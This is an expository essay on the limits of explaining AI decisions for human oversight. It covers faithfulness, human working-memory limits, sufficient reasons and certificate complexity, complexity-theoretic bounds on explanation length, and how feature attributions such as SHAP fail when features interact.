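# Overseeing AI decisions that no short explanation can capture

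## What it means for a decision to have high-dimensional reasons

Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their rules for turning inputs into decisions from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Banks use these models to decide on loans and hospitals use them to read scans, and the people responsible for them often want to know why a model made a particular decision. Sometimes one sentence is a complete answer, but in other cases a complete answer runs to thousands of items, and any version short enough to read leaves out most of what produced the decision.

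A bank's model that refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below a fixed threshold has a single reason for its decision. A hospital's model that flags a scan because 10,000 pixels each add a little to a score has 10,000 reasons, at least in terms of pixels. Suppose the threshold for a flag is 100 and each pixel adds 0.0101, for a total of 101. Any ten pixels then account for a thousandth of the score. Removing one pixel would not change the decision, but removing any hundred would, and no particular hundred matters more than another.

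A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's internal activity, that a decision can depend on. Income is a feature, and so is the brightness of one pixel. In a neural network, a model built from layers of simple arithmetic, the internal activity consists of *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. An *interaction* is an effect of several features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a short credit history alone adds one point to a risk score, a recent change of address alone adds one, and the two together add five. The extra three points are the interaction. Interactions can make a decision hard to explain, and so can a great many small contributions, as in the scan above, which has no interactions. A decision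 can also have both.

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly states what the model's decision depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. In their view, a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending may be in the worst position of all.

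Studies of medical and language models often report the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a model gives two diseased scans scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy scans scores of 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks the diseased scan higher in three of the four diseased-healthy pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the score threshold used to classify cases as positive, and it does not show which features produced the ranking.

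### How much a person can hold in mind

A *human-scale explanation* has few enough parts for a person to hold in mind and reason with. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on all the others, so a reader cannot take the variables one at a time. Thirty academics each saw a set of bar graphs showing an interaction between made-up variables and had to complete a partial description to match the graphs. The interactions involved two to five variables, and the researchers timed the answers and asked for confidence ratings, according to the press account *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the academics did no better than chance.

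In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 86 students a version of the task with graphs about buying cakes. They compared four-way problems with problems made of two three-way interactions, which had about as many words and bars to read, so that any difference in performance would come from combining the variables. Sixty-three students got both of the three-way problems right, and 50 got both of the four-way ones right. The four-way problems also took about a quarter longer. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have put about five students in the "both right" group. Four variables are hard but well within a trained reader's ability. Du and Sun did not test five variables, so the finding that people perform at chance level with five still rests on 30 people and deliberately unfamiliar material.

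Cowan's review *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a similar number, putting the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. Earlier work had counted items, but Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, define the limit by the relations a person must process together. This difference matters a good deal for explanations. A loan officer can consider ten reasons one at a time if they simply add up, but probably cannot work out what five interacting reasons jointly imply.

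People get around the limit by chunking, which means treating several variables as one. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study that applies the same theory to patients, gives the example of speed, which a driver reads from one pointer on a dial instead of relating distance to time. But the dial alone does not show how speed would change with distance or time. Many short explanations of AI decisions seem to have the same drawback. "High-risk spending pattern" is one item to remember, but an overseer who wants to know what would have made the pattern low-risk has to go back to the variables it combines.

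An overloaded worker may also carry on with a simplified version of the task and decide wrongly, as Halford warns in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). An overseer given a faithful explanation of a seven-way interaction could do the same, and would then be reasoning about a simpler model than the one that made the decision.

### Three claims behind the word "unexplainable"

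People who call a decision unexplainable may mean that its reasons take a long time to state in the vocabulary now in use, in every vocabulary anyone has found, or in every possible vocabulary. These claims need very different evidence, and writers often shift from one to another.

It is easy to show that a decision's reasons are long in today's vocabulary, but this may mean little, because they may be short in another. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that explains an image classifier by listing the patches of the image that mattered. They note that it must fail on a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Every patch carries the tone, so no list of patches captures it, though the single word "sepia" does. The flagged scan may be a similar case. If all 10,000 pixels have equal weight, the score is average brightness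 multiplied by a constant, and "the scan is too bright" is a complete and faithful explanation.

Even if a decision's reasons are long in every vocabulary anyone has found, a vocabulary that makes them short might still exist. The strength of the evidence against one depends on how long people looked and with what tools.

A decision's reasons are *irreducible* only if no description, in any vocabulary, is both short and faithful to a stated accuracy. Establishing this takes a proof, not just failed searches for a short description. It also takes a measure of length that accounts for newly coined words, since anyone can coin the word "flaggable" for exactly the scans that the model flags and so explain every flag in one word. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses a standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function.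 Changing the programming language alters that length by at most a constant, which is the same for every function and is in effect the length of a dictionary from one language to the other. "Flaggable" is a short explanation only for someone who already has the dictionary, and the dictionary's entry for that word is as long as the model's own rule.

The measure has two drawbacks here. First, no general procedure computes it, so nobody can simply look up whether a given network is irreducible. Second, a constant small enough to ignore for a million-line program is very large relative to a four-part explanation. A human reader may spend most of their effort learning the vocabulary.

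*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that no model can operate in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. The result applies to explanations that reproduce all of a model's behaviour to arbitrary precision. A single decision can still have a short explanation if the explanation is allowed to be less accurate.

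The dispute over whether explanation is worth pursuing depends largely on these distinctions. Sceptics sometimes argue from physics, but their argument supports only the claim that some decisions have no short explanation in today's vocabulary. A layperson who asks why collider data show a new particle is given a slogan or told to study for ten years, and society accepts this because specialists understand the matter and the predictions work. Sceptics conclude that the same should be acceptable for a lending model that weighs years of payments and browsing, where no single input is crucial and small changes to several could alter the amount of the loan. This seems right about laypeople. But physicists share a compact vocabulary that lets them describe a particle's properties in a few pages, and nobody has shown whether such a vocabulary can exist for the lending model.

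A related complaint, that explanations reduce accuracy, can confuse explanation with plausibility. Suppose one marker of cancer in tissue images looks harmless and has an AUC of 0.99, while another looks alarming and has an AUC of 0.989. Doctors would prefer a model that relies on the alarming marker, but that model would incorrectly rank one more pair of cancerous and non-cancerous images in every thousand. Giving up that accuracy for the sake of appearances does sound foolish. But a model that relies on the harmless-looking marker can also be explained, by naming the marker and showing how well it tracks the disease. Doctors would just find that explanation less plausible.

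Someone who has all of a model's numbers can find out what it does on any given input by rerunning it. But an overseer usually cares about a whole class of situations that have not come up yet, cannot run them all, and often cannot say exactly which situations belong to the class. Some people hold that nothing about a model is hidden from whoever has all its numbers, but this is true only for one input at a time.

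### Size against accuracy

Since a short explanation is nearly always an approximation, it helps to ask how much accuracy each additional part buys. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the trade-off into LIME's objective:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the case to explain, and $g$ a candidate explanation from a class $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on inputs near $x$, with $\pi_x$ giving nearer inputs more weight, and $\Omega$ measures the size of $g$. LIME splits the input into words or image patches, removes random subsets of them, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The sum can have at most $K$ non-zero weights, so $\Omega$ is zero up to $K$ features and infinite above that. The paper's image explanations used ten patches. *Why Should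 I Trust You?* justifies the cap by arguing that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight.

As $K$ increases from one, the smallest achievable error forms a curve. Rao defines such a curve for explanations of any form, with size measured by program length. The function $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the least error that any explanation of size at most $k$ can reach, and $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the smallest size that brings the error down to $\delta$. The least error never rises as the allowed size grows. For the refused loan, the curve falls to zero at a size of one. When the scan is described in pixels, ten features still leave 99.9 per cent of the score unaccounted for, but when it is described by average brightness, the same model's curve also falls to zero at a size of one. A decision's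 reasons are irreducible when the curve stays above the stated error at every human-scale size, whichever vocabulary the explainer picks.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) still treats an explanation as a low-complexity model that closely imitates the original on some region of inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows the trade-off between size and faithfulness in an experiment on images of handwritten digits. Its networks learn to give a sufficient reason with each answer, meaning a set of pixels that, when held fixed, keeps the answer the same whatever values the other pixels take. Penalizing size more heavily during training made these sets smaller but less faithful. The whole image is always a faithful reason, while the empty set generally is not.

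The trade-off between an explanation's simplicity and its faithfulness also depends on the model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes the usual remedy for noisy image explanations, which is to explain a smoothed stand-in for the network, at some loss of faithfulness. In the paper, making the network itself rely less on fine detail also produced simpler explanations.

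An explanation with low error on the curve can still mislead, because the error is an average. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME's average error around a case with its error on inputs that share the features it names. LIME leads on the first measure but not on the second. The second measure covers the cases where a reader will apply the explanation. If LIME's explanation is "refused because of low income and a short credit history", the reader will assume it holds for other applicants with low incomes and short histories. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, and separately for different kinds of input, because an approximation loses information by definition and will always fail on some input.

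### What an overseer needs reasons for

How much error is tolerable depends on what an overseer will use the reasons for. The overseer may want to predict the model's next decision, spot a wrong basis for its decisions, correct the model, or answer the person affected.

Prediction is the most demanding of these. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test in which people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and predict what the model will decide. Anything the explanation omits could make their prediction wrong. If it named only ten of a scan's 10,000 pixels, people would have to guess the model's decision on the next scan.

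A short explanation can be enough to show that a model is judging by the wrong features. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model was meant to judge by. They also trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of the posts containing it were in the atheism class. One absurd word on a short list is enough to reject a model, but a sensible list is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the model may also rely on wrong features the list left out.

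To correct a model, someone needs a cause they can act on. In the newsgroup case the causes were individual words, and non-experts using LIME greatly improved a classifier by deleting the ones it should have ignored. When the cause is a faint pattern across a whole image, there is no single item to delete, but an engineer who suspects the pattern can still change the training data.

The person affected by a decision needs a different kind of explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers a loan applicant and a patient at risk of heart disease, each given a list of things to change. The list should be reasonably short, and acting on any item should change the output. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions, by contrast, will accept a long list with some false leads to avoid missing a real one. The refused applicant can at least check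 the income figure and dispute it, but a patient who learns that 10,000 pixels added up to 101 can't use that explanation, even though it is faithful.

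## How short a true explanation can be

"The bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was below the threshold" gives a *sufficient reason*, since no change to the other features would reverse the refusal. For a given model and input there is a smallest set of features that settles the decision in this way, and its size is a definite number. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and information computations need, call a sufficient reason a certificate. They call the size of the smallest one the decision's *certificate complexity*. For a model $f$ and an input $x$,

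$$C(f,x)=\min\{|S| : f(y)=f(x)\ \text{for every input } y \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S\}$$

This number is one for the refused loan. The standard is strict because the decision must stay the same for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that no real applicant has.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, use a weaker standard. They hold the features in $S$ at their actual values and fill in the rest at random. The set is an $\varepsilon$-error certificate if the decision then changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

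$$\Pr_{y}\left[f(y)\neq f(x)\mid y_S=x_S\right]\le\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the reason preserves the decision in at least 95 per cent of random completions. Allowing some error can make a reason much shorter. Blanc and colleagues point out that a single feature can be a reason with 1 per cent error even when the only reason that guarantees the decision is the entire input.

### An example with 10,001 votes

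Suppose a model uses 10,001 yes-or-no features and follows a parity rule, approving a case if the number of yeses is odd. If an explanation gives the values of 10,000 features and a fair coin decides the last one, the number of yeses is equally likely to be odd or even. An explanation must therefore include all 10,001 features to give a confidence above one half.

Under a majority rule, the model approves a case if at least 5,001 votes are yes. A certain reason for an approval has to name 5,001 yes votes, since with only 5,000 named the other 5,001 could all be no. At 95 per cent the list is far shorter. If it names $k$ yes votes, $10{,}001-k$ votes remain, and at least $5{,}001-k$ of those must be yes. Fair coins produce $(10{,}001-k)/2$ yes votes on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}001-k}/2$. After the usual half-vote correction for whole numbers, the average exceeds the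 requirement by $k/2$. Dividing this margin by the standard deviation gives

$$z=\frac{k}{\sqrt{10{,}001-k}}$$

and the confidence is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Yes votes named | Confidence in the approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 51.6% |
| 50 | 69.2% |
| 100 | 84.3% |
| 163 | 94.98% |
| 164 | 95.09% |
| 5,001 | 100% |

The shortest explanation that gives 95 per cent confidence in the decision names 164 votes, about a thirtieth of the number needed for certainty. A person can't hold that many in mind, and naming only four predicts the decision barely better than a coin toss. The number needed grows roughly with the square root of the total number of votes, so an explanation for a model with a million votes would have to name about 1,640.

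Suppose the votes in one case split 5,050 to 4,951 in favour. A reason that lists 164 of the yes votes is true in the sense that it meets its 95 per cent standard. But flipping any 50 yes votes leaves 5,000 against 5,001 and reverses the decision, and all 50 can come from the 4,886 yes votes that the reason leaves out. The yes votes also contain 30 groups of 164 with no member in common, and each group is an equally good reason, so two auditors could receive true explanations of the same decision that share no features.

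The 95 per cent figure also depends heavily on treating each unnamed vote as a fair coin flip. If each has a 49 per cent chance of being yes instead of 50, the average number of yes votes among them drops by about 98, and the same 164-vote reason preserves the decision only 37 per cent of the time. A confidence figure for a short reason therefore means little without a description of the inputs behind it.

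Both rules still fit in a sentence. "The number of yes votes was odd" completely and faithfully explains a parity decision, although no partial list of votes can explain it at all. Certificate complexity measures only the length of explanations that list individual features, so a decision with a high value may still have a short explanation of another kind. A decision tree, by contrast, can be too long to read even though each of its decisions has a short explanation. It asks one question at a time and picks the next according to the answer. If it asks 20 yes/no questions in a row, it can have more than a million endpoints, but the reason for each decision includes at most 20 features.

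### Finding a short reason

Blanc and colleagues use this property of trees to find short reasons in models that are not trees. Their algorithm follows one input's path through a tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree, which may be too large to store. At each step it looks for the feature whose value most stabilizes the model's output under random noise, adds that feature to the reason and fixes it at its actual value. It then tests the finished reason by filling in the other features at random, and returns nothing if the error is too high. The algorithm only needs to run the model on inputs it chooses.

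The guarantee covers any model with yes/no features. For a fraction $1-\delta$ of inputs, the algorithm returns an $\varepsilon$-error certificate whose size is at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the model's average certificate complexity. The running time is polynomial in the same quantities and the number of features. An earlier greedy method has no such guarantee. Blanc and colleagues note that for some models with a certificate complexity of about two, it returns a list that grows in proportion to the number of features.

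The theorem's conditions limit its use for oversight. The inputs must be uniformly random, which loan applications and scans are not. The algorithm may fail on a small share of inputs, which could include the one behind a disputed decision. A polynomial bound may also be too loose to help a human reader, since the cube of four already allows a reason with 64 features. The bound also depends on the average certificate complexity over all inputs. Under the majority rule, every input has a certificate complexity of 5,001, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a short reason, although one with 164 votes exists.

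Without such conditions, finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, trace the hardness results back to Barceló and colleagues, who proved in 2020 that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees. A fast general method would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, proving that P equals NP. For neural networks the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which is probably worse still. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is easy for a tree, where the difficulty lies in searching through the sets, but for a neural network even checking one set means ruling out every completion that would change the answer.

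Even finding a reason close to the smallest is hard in general. Blanc and colleagues cite a result for circuits, which are models built from logic gates. Let $d$ be the number of features and $\alpha$ any positive number. Unless P equals NP, every fast algorithm will sometimes misjudge the length of the shortest $\varepsilon$-error certificate by a factor of more than $d^{1-\alpha}$. The result concerns growth as $d$ increases, but to give a sense of scale, the factor is about 4,000 with 10,001 features and $\alpha=0.1$. Bassan and colleagues prove that no bounded approximation is possible for neural networks or for ensembles of trees, even when the reference data consist of a single case.

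A more modest aim is to find a reason from which nothing can be dropped, even if a different reason would be shorter. In a decision tree, this is easy for reasons that guarantee the decision. For reasons that need only hold with high probability, it is NP-hard, even for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. Adding a true fact to such a reason can weaken it. In the majority example, 164 yes votes give a confidence of 95.09 per cent, but also naming one of the no votes lowers it to 94.99 per cent. A procedure that removes features one at a time can therefore stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, but several could be removed together.

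Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty largely disappears for global reasons. A global reason is one list of features for the whole model such that fixing those features at their actual values preserves the decision with at least a stated probability, averaged over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so removing features one by one ends at a list from which nothing more can be dropped without falling below the stated probability. This removal process takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if the average is over a fixed dataset.

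But a list that is easier to find may be much longer. Under the majority rule, a reason for one decision can pick votes from the winning side, while a global list has to serve for approvals and refusals alike. If it contains $s$ of the 10,001 votes, the average confidence is approximately

$$1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{s}{10{,}001}\right)$$

which reaches 95 per cent only when $s$ is about 9,878. The shortest reason for a single approval had 164. There can also be a huge number of equally good global lists. Bassan and colleagues show that some models with $n$ features have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ of them, none of which can lose a feature. Certainty leaves exactly one such list, but it contains every feature that ever makes a difference.

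All these hardness results concern the worst case as models grow, and a particular model may be easy. A loan model with 30 yes/no features has 31,930 sets of between one and four features, and a computer can test every one of them on random completions. If none reaches 95 per cent, the overseer knows, up to sampling error, that no reason of that kind and size exists. With 10,001 features there are about 417 trillion sets of four, so the same search is impractical.

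It also helps if the model is monotone, meaning that changing a no to a yes can never turn an approval into a refusal, as is true of majority but not parity. A classic algorithm by Dana Angluin for such models starts with a list of all the yes votes in an approved case and tries to drop them one at a time. To test each drop, it reruns the model with every unlisted vote set to no, the worst case for approval. It needs at most one run per feature, and the votes left on the list guarantee approval whatever the other votes are.

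Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, cut the number of runs to the order of $k^8\log n$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the largest certificate complexity of any input. For $k=4$ and 10,001 features, that is roughly 870,000 runs before constants, so Angluin's method still needs fewer runs at this scale, and the newer method needs fewer only when inputs have far more features. Without monotonicity, long reasons are much harder to find than short ones, because any method needs at least on the order of $2^k$ runs, which is 16 for four-feature reasons and more than a billion for 30-feature ones.

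### Explaining a whole model in any vocabulary

Rao's theorems cover explanations of every form, not only lists of features, because they measure size by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. His complexity gap theorem states that if an explanation $g$ of a model $f$ has $K(g)<K(f)-c$, for a constant $c$, then $g$ and $f$ give different answers on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, any program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so the shortest program for $f$ could not be longer than the shortest one for $g$.

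The theorem rules out short explanations that are exactly right everywhere, but it doesn't establish how wrong a short explanation has to be. The model with 10,001 votes has $2^{10{,}001}$ possible inputs, a number with 3,011 digits, so an explanation that fails on only one of them would be perfect for every practical purpose.

Rao's result on random functions does quantify the error. If a rule is picked at random from all the yes/no rules on $n$ yes/no features, then with overwhelming probability every explanation below a certain length gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao puts that length at nearly $2^n$ bits, the size of a table listing every answer, but this is too high. A program that lists the answers for 60 per cent of the inputs and returns "no" for the rest takes little more than $0.6\times2^n$ bits and is wrong on about 20 per cent of inputs. Rao's argument does hold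 for lengths up to about $0.18\times2^n$ bits. For 20 features that is roughly 189,000 bits, or 27,000 characters of plain text.

Even with this correction, the result shows that nearly all possible rules have no short explanation, whatever the vocabulary and even with generous room for error. But a random rule has no pattern that carries over from training examples to new cases, so no model could learn to predict it on cases it had not seen. Useful models come from the small remainder, to which the theorem does not apply. There is also no general way to prove that a particular large network is as complex as it looks. Gregory Chaitin proved that any fixed set of consistent axioms can establish lower bounds on program length only up to some limit.

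Models whose output changes smoothly are closer to those in use. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. For such functions of $d$ features, each between 0 and 1, Rao bounds the size of the shortest explanation with error at most $\delta$:

$$\kappa_f(\delta)=O\!\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d}\log\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

The construction divides the input space into a grid and stores the model's output at the centre of each cell. Each side of the grid needs at least $L\sqrt{d}/(2\delta)$ cells. With $L=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the grid needs 64 cells for two features and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

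This is an upper bound, because the grid always works but a much shorter explanation may work too. For example, the average of ten features is smooth and takes one line to describe. Rao adds a lower bound on the error, of the order of $L\cdot2^{-k/d}$ for explanations of $k$ bits, and concludes that exponential growth with the number of features is intrinsic. But solving the bound for $k$ shows only that $k$ must grow in proportion to $d$. With ten features, it requires about 33 bits, constants aside, compared with the grid's trillion cells. The bound also cannot hold for every smooth function, since a constant function satisfies the Lipschitz condition and can be described exactly in a few bits.

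For the worst smooth functions, a counting argument shows that the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. If we divide the ten-dimensional input space into $4^{10}$ cells, about a million, and give each cell a bump of height 0.125 that points either up or down, every resulting function is smooth with $L=1$. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are $2^{4^{10}}$ functions and each needs its own explanation, so most of them need about a million bits. Some smooth models of ten features therefore have no short explanation at that accuracy, but we cannot tell which ones from smoothness alone.

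Rao also has a more hopeful result for data that occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, as real data often do. The exponent in the upper bound then falls to the dimension of that part, so it is ten for data with 1,000 features that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. An explanation can be shorter if it only has to be right about inputs that occur, though even ten dimensions required a trillion cells in the example above.

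Explanations of a model's behaviour near one input should be easier still. Rao shows that the average error of the best local explanations is never higher than that of the best global explanation of the same size, because the global explanation can also be used locally. He then claims that a local explanation within radius $r$ needs only about $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits. The proof works when $r$ is at most $\delta/L$, because the model's output then changes so little that one number approximates it throughout the region. For larger regions, the proof does not count the bits its program needs to store the right constant for each sub-region. Where the proof works, the whole explanation can be "the score here is about 0.7", which is accurate but does not name any feature or help anyone understand why the score is 0.7.

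Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error at once. The proof measures an explanation's error on the input where it does worst. For a yes/no model, one wrong answer among all possible inputs gives the maximum error, so "negligible" means no mistakes. The theorem does not cover a rule that accepts explanations correct in 95 per cent of cases, or correct for the applicant in question and others like them. More practically, Rao recommends that a duty to explain should state its purpose, the largest acceptable explanation and the largest acceptable error together. This is sensible because it may be possible to explain a model within either limit but not within both.

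### What good performance adds

Suzuki and Wang ask how long an exact explanation must be if the model also performs well. Their inequality applies to an input $x$ and an output $y$ that the environment pairs with it, such as a question and a good answer:

$$-\log Q(y\mid x)+L_\Lambda|e_x|+2\log\left(L_\Lambda|e_x|+1\right)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c$$

$Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. Its negative logarithm, the log of the perplexity, is low when the model predicts well. The explanation $e_x$ has $|e_x|$ characters of at most $L_\Lambda$ bits each, and anyone who has it can compute the model's output probabilities for $x$ to any precision. $C(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the model. Averaged over the environment, the inequality means that if good outputs are complex and the model predicts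 them well, its exact explanations must be long.

The proof uses compression. Someone who has the explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to encode $y$ in about $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the code together form a program for $y$, so their combined length can't be less than the complexity of $y$, which is the length of its shortest program. Suppose an answer has a complexity of 5,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity on it is 1,000 bits. The explanation must then be at least about 4,000 bits long, or about 570 characters of plain text, if the constant is small enough to ignore.

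A program can always produce $y$ by printing it, so $C(y\mid x)$ is at most the length of $y$ plus a constant, and the bound for a single input cannot get very large. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to flag something or refuse a loan, that length is about one bit, and the inequality puts no useful limit on the explanation. For a 300-word answer, the bound can require an explanation about as long as the answer, which a person can read in a minute or two. An explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the largest bound for any single input, up to a constant, but the inequality does not add up the bounds for different inputs. A full explanation of a model that recites a telephone directory must be as long as the directory, but the bound for each name covers only one ten-digit number, or about 33 bits.

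The bound grows if the explanation must also reproduce the model's activations, which Suzuki and Wang allow by treating them as part of the output. Even a yes/no classifier then has a long output. But an overseer who wants to know why a scan was suspicious may not need an exact copy of the activations.

The constant $c$ is another weakness. The definition of an exact explanation includes an interpreter, a program that turns the text of the explanation into probabilities, and the proof subtracts three times the interpreter's length from the bound. This is harmless if explanations are in a simple formal language. But an interpreter for ordinary English might be a language model of billions of bits, which would make the bound negative for any output a person could read.

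The source of a model's complexity also matters. Suzuki and Wang point out that their inequality would imply nothing about explanation length if it used entropy, the average unpredictability of the output, instead of program length. Log-perplexity is at least as large as entropy on average, so the performance term alone would satisfy the inequality. To show how much the two measures can differ, they describe an environment that always outputs the same long, patternless string. Its entropy is zero because the output never varies, but any program that prints the string has to contain it. A model that has learned the string predicts it perfectly, and an exact explanation of the model must be about as long as the string because it has to include what the model memorized. The bound would not require a long explanation for a model that weighed thousands of features in an intricate way before answering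 yes or no.

Their strongest illustration of an explanation too long to read is a calculation about model files. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading English day and night at 238 words a minute gets through about four billion bits a year, so reading the file would take 14 years. The file is an exact explanation that nobody can use, but the calculation does not show that every exact explanation must be nearly that long.

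Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This is reasonable advice for systems that write long texts or generate images, but the theorem gives it little support for yes/no decisions. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on approximately faithful explanations to future work.

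## What feature attributions leave out when features interact

Many explanation tools produce a *feature attribution* rather than a sufficient reason. A feature attribution gives each input feature one number for its share in the output. A loan officer might see that income contributed +0.3 to an applicant's score and credit history −0.2. LIME's weights are feature attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two other widely used methods, divide the whole output among the features.

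### From a decision to one number per feature

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. To value a partial team $S$, SHAP keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values, fills in the others from a background (usually the training data) and averages the model's outputs. Call this average $v(S)$. SHAP then considers every order in which the features could join the team, and averages how much $v$ changes when feature $j$ joins:

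$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

Integrated Gradients works on models with smooth outputs. It starts from a baseline input $b$, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, adding up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

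$$\phi_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

It can also average the result over many baselines.

Both methods are *complete*, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on the background. Both are also *linear*. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

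These properties fix only the sum of the attributions and their values when features don't interact, so they don't guarantee accuracy. When features do interact, the method has to divide the interaction's effect among them. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Shapley value splits it equally among the features involved. In the earlier risk score, a short credit history and a recent change of address each add one point alone but add five together. Compared with an applicant who has neither, SHAP gives each feature 2.5 points, which is its own point plus half of the extra three. An applicant with both might conclude that a longer credit history would lower the score by 2.5 points, when it would actually lower it by four.

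### Two models with identical attributions

Two models each take two inputs that are either 0 or 1. The first, XOR, outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The second is additive and outputs $1-(x_1+x_2)/2$. The input to explain is (1,1), and all four possible inputs are equally likely in the background distribution.

| Input | XOR | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the case to explain | 0 | 0 |
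| (0,1) or (1,0), one input flipped | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0,0), both flipped | 0 | 1 |

Both models average 0.5 over the background and output 0 here, so by completeness the attributions must add up to −0.5. For XOR, fixing the first input at 1 leaves the average at 0.5, and fixing the second as well lowers it to 0. A feature gets 0 if it is fixed first and −0.5 if it is fixed second, which averages to −0.25. In the additive model, fixing each feature lowers the average output by 0.25 in either order. SHAP therefore gives −0.25 to every feature in both models. Integrated Gradients does the same if it averages over the same four baselines and uses the smooth formula $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ for XOR.

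In the additive model, these attributions correctly predict how the output changes when inputs change. Flipping one feature raises the output by 0.5, twice the size of its attribution, and flipping both raises it by 1. Both predictions are wrong for XOR, and a reader can't tell from the attributions which model produced them.

The attributions also depend on the background. If the only baseline is (0,0), both methods give both XOR features an attribution of zero, even though flipping either input changes the output from 0 to 1. They would give the same attributions for a model that always outputs 0.

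### How far the problem extends

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions can hide a model's behaviour in far more cases than XOR. They consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved by up to a distance $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two possible responses in mind, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output changes", and chooses between them by looking only at the attributions. *Sensitivity* is the chance of recognizing a change when there is one, and *specificity* is the chance of recognizing a flat response. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the description. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its numbers,

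$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

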